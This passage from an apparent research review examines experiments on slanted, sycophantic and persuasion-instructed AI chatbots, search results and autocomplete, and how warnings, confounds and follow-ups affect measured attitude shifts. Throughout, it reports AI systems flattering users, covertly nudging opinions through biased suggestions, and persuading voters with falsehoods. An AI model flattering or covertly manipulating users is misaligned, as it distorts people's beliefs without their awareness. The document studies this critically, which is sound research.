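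How much people trust a system also does not show how much it changes their minds. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, although people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their view than those who used the unmodified one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference in opinion change.

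In some data, general trust in AI is more clearly linked to persuasion. Xu and colleagues found that a summary of benefits shifted attitudes by 0.25 points more for each extra point of trust. But they did not assign trust at random, so people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

### Agreeing systems seem fair

People tend to see a system that agrees with them as fair and one that opposes them as slanted. Sharma and colleagues' participants rated slant on a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher numbers meant a slant toward their own view. The average rating was 3.28 for the agreeing system, 3.05 for the neutral one and 2.64 for the opposing one. The opposing system's rating differed significantly from the neutral system's (p = 0.001), but the agreeing system's did not (p = 0.13). Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*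 that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The 2024 ratings are only weak evidence of an asymmetry. The opposing system scored 0.41 below the neutral one, and the agreeing system scored 0.23 above it. These gaps differ by 0.18 (95% confidence interval roughly -0.18 to 0.54, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations), so chance could explain the difference. The opposing system also scored only 0.36 below the neutral point, so its average user is unlikely to have thought it heavily slanted.

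People may notice that a chatbot agrees with them without thinking it is biased. Someone who thinks their own view is correct has little reason to see support for it as a slant. PsyPost describes research in which people often called flattering chatbots fair and honest, and trusted them more.

The asymmetry may not apply to every kind of system. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found no significant link between people's prior stance on an issue and how biased they rated an automated fact-checker. The ratings were associated with trust in AI instead. Prior stance still strongly predicted whether people endorsed the misinformation after the correction. Participants expected the fact-checker to be right only about 70% of the time, so they could dismiss an unwelcome correction as a mistake without suspecting bias.

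### Why comparing people who noticed with people who didn't can mislead

Perceived bias is a post-treatment variable, which means researchers measure it after the system may have already affected participants. Researchers can randomly assign the slant, but participants who notice it may differ from the rest in ways that also affect persuasion.

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot that argues against their view. Fifty are sceptics who never change their minds, and fifty are open-minded people who move 10 points toward the chatbot's view on a scale from 0 to 100. Noticing the slant has no effect on anyone, but sceptics are more likely to notice it.

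| | Sceptics | Open-minded people | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the slant | 40 | 10 | 2 points |
| Did not notice | 10 | 40 | 8 points |

Users who noticed the slant shifted their attitudes only a quarter as much as those who didn't. Most of them would not have shifted anyway, so the difference does not show that noticing protected them.

Comparing users who noticed the slant with those who didn't can also hide a real effect of noticing. Suppose all careful readers notice the slant and all careless readers miss it. Careful readers take in more of the arguments and would have moved 8 points, but noticing halves this to 4. Careless readers take in less and also move 4 points, so the comparison shows no difference.

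Fisher and colleagues found that recognising the bias made no significant difference, but they caution that bias detection is a post-treatment variable and that their sample may have been too small. Either problem could have affected the result.

Being persuaded may lead people to call the chatbot fair, rather than the other way around, because they now agree with it.

Controlling for perceived bias in a regression does not solve the problem, because it amounts to comparing people who gave the same rating, such as users of an agreeing system and users of an opposing system who both called it neutral. The first group is fairly typical of people who used the agreeing system, but the second consists of people who missed the opposing system's slant or did not mind it. Random assignment does not make these smaller groups alike.

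A better approach is to randomly change what people believe about a system and leave its instructions the same.

### Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, took this approach with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that contradict the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Participants had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without fabricating evidence.

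Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The general notice group read that AI systems may still show bias despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word.
- The light partisan group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the side of the party they opposed.
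- The strong partisan group read the same text and some facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. They also saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, 0.93 points in the light partisan group, and 0.86 points in the strong partisan group. The messages therefore reduced persuasion by 23% in the light partisan group (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and 28% in the strong partisan group (16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% in the strong partisan group.

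The general notice made almost no difference. Adjusted for topic and initial agreement, the gap from the control group was 0.03 points (confidence interval about -0.15 to 0.20). Even the upper end would mean only about 17% less persuasion.

The partisan messages changed how biased ChatGPT seemed to both Democrats and Republicans. Participants in the strong partisan group also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. The transcripts showed little sign that people stopped paying attention or dismissed what it told them, both of which the researchers had considered possible. The messages had about the same effect on people who trusted AI before the conversation as on those who did not.

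DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the messages at random, so their experiment avoids the problem of comparing noticers with non-noticers. But it measures the effect of the messages, which may have done more than raise perceived bias. A photograph of Altman with a disliked politician could also have made people think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans and defend their side. People who notice a slant in a chatbot's answers on their own don't get that reminder.

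Even the strong message left 72% of the persuasive effect in place. If noticing a slant works similarly, it would make an opposing system less persuasive but not ineffective. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots fit this pattern, since people saw them as highly biased and still became less extreme. Perceived bias alone therefore probably does not explain why the 2024 opposing system did not persuade its users, especially since they saw only a mild slant.

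Resistance to persuasion can be a disadvantage. The chatbot in this experiment argued for the consensus among economists, so the partisan messages left more people with beliefs that most experts reject.

### Warning people that a chatbot may try to persuade them

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that mentioned no party. It said that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

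In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment learned which side the chatbot would take.

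| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in shift (points out of 100) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| 2 | General | 3.23 | 0.053 |
| 2 | General, plus the side the chatbot would take | 3.50 | 0.046 |

Knowing the chatbot's side made no significant difference beyond the general warning (p = 0.86). Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

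The estimate that the warning cut the shift by about half depends on how the results are averaged. Orchinik and Rand converted the effect for each topic or type of argument into a percentage, then combined the percentages. When they combined the effects in points instead, the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points, about 24% of the 8.42-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the results differently, and the size of the shift varied a lot between topics. The warning clearly helped, but it may have removed closer to a quarter of the average shift than half.

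People became harder to persuade without losing much trust in AI generally. That trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not significant, and the confidence interval ranged from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong message reduced general trust by only 0.10 standard deviations, but it reduced how persuasive people thought the conversation had been by 0.31 standard deviations.

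A longer lesson can also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model being trained. The exercise improved their self-reported knowledge of AI and made them less likely to be persuaded, but did not change their trust in AI. Neither trust nor self-reported knowledge significantly predicted persuasion, so it is unclear why the exercise worked. People may learn to question a particular argument without becoming more suspicious of AI as a whole, and a trust questionnaire would not measure that.

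### A writing assistant whose influence survived a warning

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied slant in the autocomplete suggestions people see as they write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring standardised tests, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who got the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole shift.

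The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to cause it, but this comparison has the same weakness as one based on who noticed the bias. People who reject every suggestion may differ from the average participant, and the control group has no equivalent people to compare them with.

The second experiment included 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned to one side. Attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, but not in the control group. Most people who saw biased suggestions considered the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

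The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

The second experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning. If it had four groups of similar size, each had about 270 people. A warning that weakened a half-point shift by 28%, as the strong partisan message did in the ChatGPT experiment, would change the average by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The experiment would have been more likely to detect the effect of a warning that eliminated the shift.

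### Why some warnings worked and others did not

A warning doesn't need to suggest a threat from the opposing party to work, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without mentioning a party. But such a threat may help. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan messages worked and their general notice did not, which suggests that people respond when they think a chatbot is working for the other side.

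The wording of the general warnings may matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that bias is a flaw AI companies try to correct, which could have reassured them. Orchinik and Rand told participants that the chatbot might be trying to manipulate them by presenting only one side. According to Scientific American, participants in the writing experiment were warned that the AI might expose them to misinformation. Someone looking for false statements would find little to object to in an accurate but one-sided suggestion. No experiment has compared these wordings directly, and the studies also used different topics and chatbots.

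The way the AI delivers its arguments is another plausible reason. In a chat, the arguments clearly come from the AI, and a warned user can argue back, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. An autocomplete suggestion becomes part of the user's own sentence. Williams-Ceci suggests this could change attitudes because people might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to remember. Distrusting the AI would not necessarily prevent any of these.

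Timing alone is a less convincing explanation, because both warnings came beforehand. Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion by warning people before the conversation, but a warning before writing did not help in the autocomplete experiment. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a reminder alongside each biased suggestion, but her team has not yet tested this.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers some support for that idea. In the first two of its three experiments on a classification task, warnings made people less likely to copy a biased AI's mistakes. In the third, a general warning helped when people later made decisions alone, but it did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them. People may forget a warning most easily when a suggestion is on the screen. That cannot fully explain the writing experiment, though, because participants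 gave their final opinions after they had finished writing.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same warning to people who chat with an AI and people who write with its suggestions, and vary whether the warning appears once or next to every message. They would also need to test systems that agree with their users, because the chatbots in the two successful warning experiments mostly argued against people's existing views. Users are already more likely to suspect a slant when a chatbot disagrees with them. If they learn that it favours their own side, they might become more cautious or find it more trustworthy.

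## Familiarity, session length and other rival explanations

When researchers compare slanted systems, factors other than perceived bias can also create an apparent shift in attitudes or hide a real one. Users of one system may learn more or search for longer than users of another, or may simply give a different answer the second time a researcher asks.

### Learning about the topic

People who read about a policy may change their view because they now understand it, whichever way the answers lean. If users learned more from an agreeing system than from a neutral one, the difference between the groups could come from learning instead of slant.

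The table shows the average familiarity gains that Sharma and colleagues reported, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, alongside the attitude changes. The web search group comes from Study 1.

| System | Familiarity gain | Confirmatory attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Neutral chat | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Agreeing chat | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Opposing chat | 0.57 | 0.08 |

The gains for the three chat systems did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). The gains also do not correspond to the attitude changes, since web searchers reported the largest gain but hardly changed their attitudes.

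The agreeing group gained 0.22 points more familiarity than the neutral group. This difference was not significant, but the gains may not have been equal, since the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about -0.09 to 0.53. Even so, learning is an unlikely explanation for the attitude result. The neutral group gained 0.41 points of familiarity with no average change in attitude, so the agreeing group's extra 0.22 points would have had to produce its entire 0.27-point change in attitude.

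Slant may still work through learning. Someone who reads six arguments for funding sanctuary cities and one against becomes both more familiar with the topic and more favourable to the funding. A familiarity rating does not show which side's arguments the person learned, or whether they only feel informed.

Chatbots can also shift attitudes when nobody has told them to take a side. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel as an active control. The researchers compared opinion changes on 65 proposals with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy chats (p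 = 0.02 for general political questions and p = 0.01 for questions about AI). The travel chats showed no such pattern.

This suggests that people were responding to information, since the polls give their participants balanced material. Slant could also explain the correlation, because a model that leaned the same way as the deliberating citizens would produce the same result. The travel group was also a third the size of the policy group, which made a correlation harder to detect there.

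Researchers measure prior familiarity, unlike familiarity gain, before the session, and random assignment makes it an unlikely reason for one group to move more than another. It can act as a moderator, meaning that the same slant affects people differently depending on how familiar they already are with the subject. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, participants rated their familiarity with Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton at about 8 out of 10 and with two Australian politicians at about 1, and preferences shifted much more between the Australians than between Trump and Clinton. The experiments also used different platforms, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

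Familiarity gain occurs after the session begins, so adjusting for it in a regression raises the same problem as adjusting for perceived bias. It could also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A better design would randomly vary the slant and the amount of new information separately, then test people on the arguments for each side.

### Ceilings and regression to the mean

A supporter who starts at 6 on a six-point scale can't move any higher. Suppose that, of 100 supporters, 40 start at 4, 30 at 5 and 30 at 6, and that an agreeing system would move half of each group up one step if the scale allowed it. Twenty of the people at 4 and 15 of those at 5 move up, but nobody at 6 can, so the average change is 0.35 instead of 0.50. An opposing system of the same strength would move half of each group down one step, for an average change of 0.50. The ceiling therefore makes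 agreeing systems look weaker than they are.

Regression to the mean can shift ratings even when attitudes haven't changed. Any rating contains some chance error, so people who give an unusually high or low answer once tend to give one closer to the average next time.

Confirmatory attitude change is especially exposed to this because the first rating determines which direction counts as positive. Suppose 100 people with no opinion have to choose between 3 and 4 on the six-point scale, and choose at random each time. At the start, 50 choose 4 and are counted as "supporters", and 50 choose 3 and are counted as "opponents". After the session, half of the supporters choose 3 and half of the opponents choose 4, so 50 people score -1 and the other 50 score 0. Nobody has changed their mind, but the average confirmatory change is -0.5, which looks like a large softening of opinion.

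If such people made up a fifth of a study, they would pull its average down by 0.10, more than a third of the change that Sharma and colleagues found with the agreeing system. A study therefore needs a neutral group. Undecided people in that group answer just as randomly, so subtracting the group's average removes their effect. The neutral group's own score of 0.00 could mean that nobody moved, or that a slight strengthening of opinions cancelled out the regression.

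Hewitt and colleagues' experiment shows why a comparison group matters. After the policy chats, the standard deviation of people's opinions was about 0.1 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. This increase was significant compared with the same people's earlier ratings (p < 0.01) and could have been reported as polarisation, but it was not significant compared with the travel group (p = 0.07).

A study needs an active control to separate the effect of learning from regression to the mean. A neutral group is not enough, because its members also read about the topic.

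### Guessing what the study is about

Participants who state an opinion, use a system that argues for one side and then state their opinion again may guess what the researchers are looking for. Some may adjust their answer to be helpful, while others may repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide a real shift. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses demand characteristics. Comparing groups removes their influence only if people in every group make the same guess, and a balanced chatbot gives fewer hints than a slanted one.

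Some evidence suggests the problem is smaller than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites work by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the effects. This eases the concern that participants try to please the researchers more than the concern that they try to look consistent, since knowing the hypothesis would not remove the second motive.

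Many researchers ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly can bias the results, because a strongly slanted system makes the purpose easier to guess, so more of its users would be dropped than users of a neutral one. Leaving time between the opinion ratings and the session is safer. In the autocomplete experiment on topics such as fracking and the death penalty, participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so they were less likely to connect those ratings with the session or to remember their answers.

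### Longer sessions and repeated searches

"Session length" can mean minutes, the number of queries or the amount of information a person takes in. In Study 2 by Sharma and colleagues, people took an average of 21.15 minutes with either the agreeing or the opposing system and 19.61 minutes with the neutral one, but these times include the questionnaires and the essay. They averaged 3.65 queries with the agreeing system, 3.53 with the neutral one and 3.88 with the opposing one, and the differences were not significant. The number of queries is a poor explanation for the results, because people asked the opposing system the most questions and it did not persuade them. Neither measure shows how much of each answer people read.

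Comparing people who chose long sessions with people who chose short ones would not show whether session length itself shifts attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants could leave a political conversation after two turns but stayed for seven on average. Those who stayed longest may have been the most interested or the most willing to listen.

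In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) had all 1,321 participants make three searches on one of four topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Participants rated their attitude from -3 to +3 after each search. They used ordinary result pages, not a chatbot. Some saw only balanced pages, others saw one or two pages that ranked results supporting their own view first, and others saw pages that ranked opposing results first.

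| Search | Average change, positive if toward the prior view | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | -0.76 | 0.81 |
| Second | -0.08 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Nearly all the average change came after the first search, when people became less extreme. Slant is an unlikely cause, because the change did not differ significantly between the biased and balanced conditions. People may have learned something, since even the most biased pages included results from both sides and everyone had to open at least three.

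The timing also fits regression to the mean. People whose first rating was too extreme by chance would, on average, give a more moderate second rating, with no further shift expected at the third or fourth. The researchers excluded people who were neutral on all four topics and assigned the rest a topic on which they held an opinion, so they may have selected some people whose first rating overstated their view.

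The size of the change is harder to explain by regression to the mean, because people regress toward their population's average, not toward zero, and the average starting rating was already 1.9 in favour. Wang and Liu suggest that participants may also have assumed they were supposed to change their minds. A group that answered the attitude question four times without searching would have shown how much of the 0.76 change was unrelated to the search results.

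Preferences kept moving for longer in the three experiments on the multiple exposure effect (1,488 participants in total). Participants saw three rounds of material favouring the same candidate and rated their preference after each round on a scale from -5 to 5. The table shows the total shift toward the favoured candidate since the start.

| Material | After one round | After two | After three |
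|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on Trump and Clinton | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Tweets on two Australian candidates | 1.83 | 2.31 | 2.64 |
| Voice assistant's answers on the same Australians | 2.08 | 2.81 | 3.18 |

Each round added less than the one before, although the researchers call the effect additive. In the search experiment, the third round added only 0.02 points. In the voice experiment, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate had risen by 98.6% after the third round. If about half of the participants supported that candidate at the start, almost everyone did by the end, so the vote question could show almost no further shift.

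The search experiment also had a group that searched only once, and its preferences shifted by 0.62 points, slightly more than the other group's did after three searches. After its first search, the other group had shifted by 0.40 points. Both groups had done the same thing up to then, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.40 is probably chance, and it is as large as the whole gain from the extra searches. On the vote question, however, supporters increased by 11.5% after one search and by 22.6% after three (p = 0.006). The evidence that repeated searching adds to the effect therefore depends on which question is used.

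Even a clear increase could be due to repetition, new arguments or extra time spent searching. In the second round, 10 of the 30 search results were repeats and 20 were new. People who searched three times also spent about 19 minutes searching, compared with about 8 for those who searched once.

People seem to change their minds at different rates during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and asked people to rate their belief after each of its messages. They sorted 84 sets of ratings into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster barely changed their belief, while the 40 in the other shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The clusters may not be two types of person, since the method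 divides people into groups even when they differ only by degree. But if the drift back is real, a chat that stops early could appear more persuasive than the same chat would if it continued.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to one search or three, and giving some of the three-search group the same material each time. Some participants should rate their attitude only at the end, because answering the same question four times may affect the answers.

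### Search results followed by a podcast

People may also meet the same slant in different formats. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 Americans a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on one of six topics, including abortion and whether obesity is a disease. Half got the search results first and half got the podcast first. The two formats either favoured the same side of the issue or favoured neither side, regardless of the participant's own view. Participants rated their attitude from -3 to +3 before the first format, between the two, and after the second.

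Whether people started with the podcast did not significantly affect how their attitudes later changed. The paper reports that people who started with it changed their attitudes more (p = 0.034), but the coefficient behind this claim measures the difference between the two groups before anyone had read or heard anything. The researchers assigned the order at random, so that difference was presumably due to chance.

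The results by slant are more informative about accumulation. The table shows how much more each slanted group's attitude rose or fell than the attitude of the balanced group with the same order. Each total is the sum of the two changes.

| Order | Side favoured | After the first format | After the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | For | -0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Search first | Against | 0.35 | -0.51 | -0.16 |
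| Podcast first | For | 0.64 | -0.28 | 0.36 |
| Podcast first | Against | -0.44 | -0.17 | -0.61 |

Of the eight changes, only the 0.64 (p = 0.04) and the -0.51 (p = 0.02) were significant. Most of the -0.51 reversed an earlier change in the same people, although on its own it looks like a second round of slanted material pushing them further. The second change reversed the first in three of the four rows. Chance errors in the middle rating would produce this pattern, because an error that raises the first change lowers the second by the same amount.

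The totals are larger when the podcast came first, but each row compares only about 80 people with about 80 others, so the difference may be worth testing in a bigger study.

### Too many tests, too few people

If a slanted system had no effect, eight independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. A simple correction would require p < 0.006 in each test, and neither podcast result meets that threshold.

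Splitting people into subgroups adds tests. Wang and Liu divided participants by the strength of their attitude, their knowledge and their openness to other views. They found that the position of the biased page mattered only among less open people, in groups of 19 to 46 people. In that subgroup, attitudes softened by 1.27 points when only the first page was biased and by 0.59 when the first two were. It is hard to see why a second biased page would halve the effect, and chance is the simplest explanation. Researchers can guard against such findings by publishing their main outcome and analysis plan in advance, as Hewitt and colleagues did.

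Coarse scales make small shifts harder to detect. The 2.68-point rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found on a 100-point scale would be 0.13 of a step on a six-point scale, so most people would choose the same answer before and after. In a large sample, enough people would change their answers to move the average, but a small study could miss the shift.

Asking several questions also helps, because chance errors partly cancel out. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment that averaged three attitude questions on 0–100 sliders. The average's reliability, measured by how closely the answers agreed, was 0.90 before the conversation and 0.92 after it, where 1 would mean no random error. By a standard formula, a single question would have had a reliability of about 0.75 before the conversation, so random error would have made up about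 a quarter of the variation in ratings instead of a tenth.

The number of people a study needs rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two equal groups at the 0.05 level, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 people per group. A study with 75 per group, like the 2024 search experiment, would detect such an effect only about 23% of the time. The observed difference would also have to be at least 0.32 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by 60% or more.

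Adjusting for each person's first rating reduces the number of people a study needs. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance in second ratings, and about 141 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing whether familiarity moderates the effect takes far more people. Without the adjustment, a study would need about 3,100 people in total to detect that a slant's effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones, four times as many as the unadjusted basic comparison needs.

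### Why one sitting is a poor guide to months of use

Participants who run three searches in half an hour have little time to forget an argument, hear the other side from a friend or read the news, and they still remember the rating they gave a few minutes earlier. Over several months, people have time for all three, forget their earlier ratings and can stop using a system they find irritating. A shift that levels off after three searches might start growing again the next week with new material, or it might fade between sessions as fast as it builds up.

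Reactions to chatbots change with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the model acted like a friend and others stayed formal. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging out of 100 in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions. With only one session, the researchers would have overestimated how engaging people found the friendly model and missed the growing attachment.

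These results concern feelings about a chatbot, so they can't be used to forecast political attitudes. But they do show that multiplying the effect of one session by twenty can give the wrong size and direction for the effect of twenty sessions.

Long studies need comparison groups as much as short ones do. In *Tailored to you* (2026), another study with repeated sessions, people in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. If the study had included only one group, the researchers might have attributed the rise to how that version of the chatbot behaved. Kirk and colleagues found no such trend in how helpful people thought their model was, so the rise may depend on the chatbot or the task.

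*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt to slanted search. The study randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. A version for search would replace personal problems with disputed policies and measure attitudes every week. It would also have to track who drops out, because 15.7% of chatbot users did not finish the original study, compared with 10% of the group without one. If people who dislike being contradicted quit an opposing system sooner, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it is.

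## How much of the shift remains after weeks or months

Most experiments on slanted search end when the session ends. Sharma and colleagues did not contact their participants again, and Xu and colleagues measured attitudes only once. Only immediate effects are known for Fisher and colleagues' liberal and conservative chatbots, Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots, and the slanted information about ranked-choice voting.

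Most of the evidence on persistence comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. These chatbots argue for a position for several minutes, while a slanted search system answers questions and leaves things out. People may also be more guarded with a chatbot. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in a large study of election chatbots knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which search users have no reason to expect. These studies show how fast persuasion by a language model fades, but they are only indirect evidence about slanted search.

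Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people:

retention = (T₂ - C₂) / (T₁ - C₁)

T is the average attitude rating of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, and C is the average in the control group. Ratings right after the session are marked 1, and ratings at follow-up are marked 2. If chatbot users are 10 points above the control group after the session and 4 points above it a month later, retention is 40%.

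If the news raised everyone's support by 5 points during that month, the chatbot users would be 9 points above where they started, and a study without a control group would report 90% retention instead of 40%.

### Policy attitudes after one month and after ten

In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults talked to language models about political issues, and the researchers questioned them again a month later. For GPT-4o, 36% of the first conversation's immediate effect on attitudes remained, as did 42% of the second's (p < 0.001 for each).

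A conversation with GPT-4o was also 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the model. Together these figures imply that a conversation shifted attitudes by about 10 points immediately, and that roughly 4 of those points remained after a month. A search summary is more like the short message, so its effect might fade at a different rate than a conversation's.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals and then had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

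In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table shows the difference from the control group in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | At follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (-1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

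The rounded figures for AI give 15%, so the researchers presumably calculated 14% from unrounded ones. Both percentages are imprecise because, even if the immediate effect is exactly 12.9 points, the interval for the remaining effect means that between 3% and 26% of it was retained.

AI was still significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders, by 1.5 points. The evidence that its effect also faded more slowly is much weaker. If the human persuaders had retained the same 14% of their initial effect, their effect at follow-up would have been about 1 point, well within their confidence interval.

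In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, everyone who returned got another £1 to divide, and neither effect was detectable.

This does not show that the effect on donations faded faster than the effect on attitudes. If 14% of the donation effect had remained, AI would have raised donations by about 3 pence. The immediate estimate had a margin of error of 4.7 pence either way, so an effect of 3 pence would have been easy to miss.

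### A shift that fades quickly and then slowly

The simplest model of forgetting is exponential decay, in which a shift loses the same proportion of what is left every month. The effect after t months is:

E(t) = E(0) × r^t

If 40% of the shift survived each month, in line with the one-month follow-up, about 0.01% (0.4^10) would be left after ten months. An initial shift of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points remained.

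The one-month and ten-month results do not fit a single constant rate of decay. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month and 14% remained after ten months, 82% should have remained after one month. The one-month result implies that the shift halves about every three weeks, while the ten-month result implies that it halves about every three and a half months.

Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants returned after only five months, but the mismatch remains even for them. At r = 0.4, about 1% of the shift would be left by then, which is below 3%, the low end of the range for the study's result.

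One model that fits both results divides the shift into a permanent part and a temporary part. If 14% of the shift is permanent and 30% of the temporary part survives each month, about 40% of the shift remains after one month (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3) and about 14% after ten months. The same pattern can arise if people forget at different rates. Those who forget quickly return to their earlier views in the first weeks, and the average then depends on those who forget slowly.

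Two points cannot confirm this model, since many other curves pass through them. They also come from different experiments. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o, while the later study covered only ten issues and used six language models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Researchers would need to question the same people several times to find the shape of the curve.

### Candidates in three national elections

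In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for only one candidate, so some participants talked to a chatbot that supported their candidate and others to one that supported the opponent.

*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News describes a late summer 2024 study in which more than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. People who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they opposed moved toward that candidate by almost 4 points in one camp and about 2.3 points in the other. In studies of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift among opponents was about 10 points.

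In the US, a chatbot that argued for the participant's own candidate had little effect on preferences, but it raised participants' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters. In Canada, the increase was not significant for supporters of either main candidate, and in Poland it was significant only for supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski. Many people could not report an increase because the typical supporter had already put their likelihood of voting at or close to 100%.

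The researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 16% did not respond. To estimate how much of the effect was left, they used each person's own changes. Let t0 be the rating before the conversation, t1 the one right after it and t2 the one at follow-up. The regression was:

t2 - t0 = a + b(t1 - t0) + c × t0

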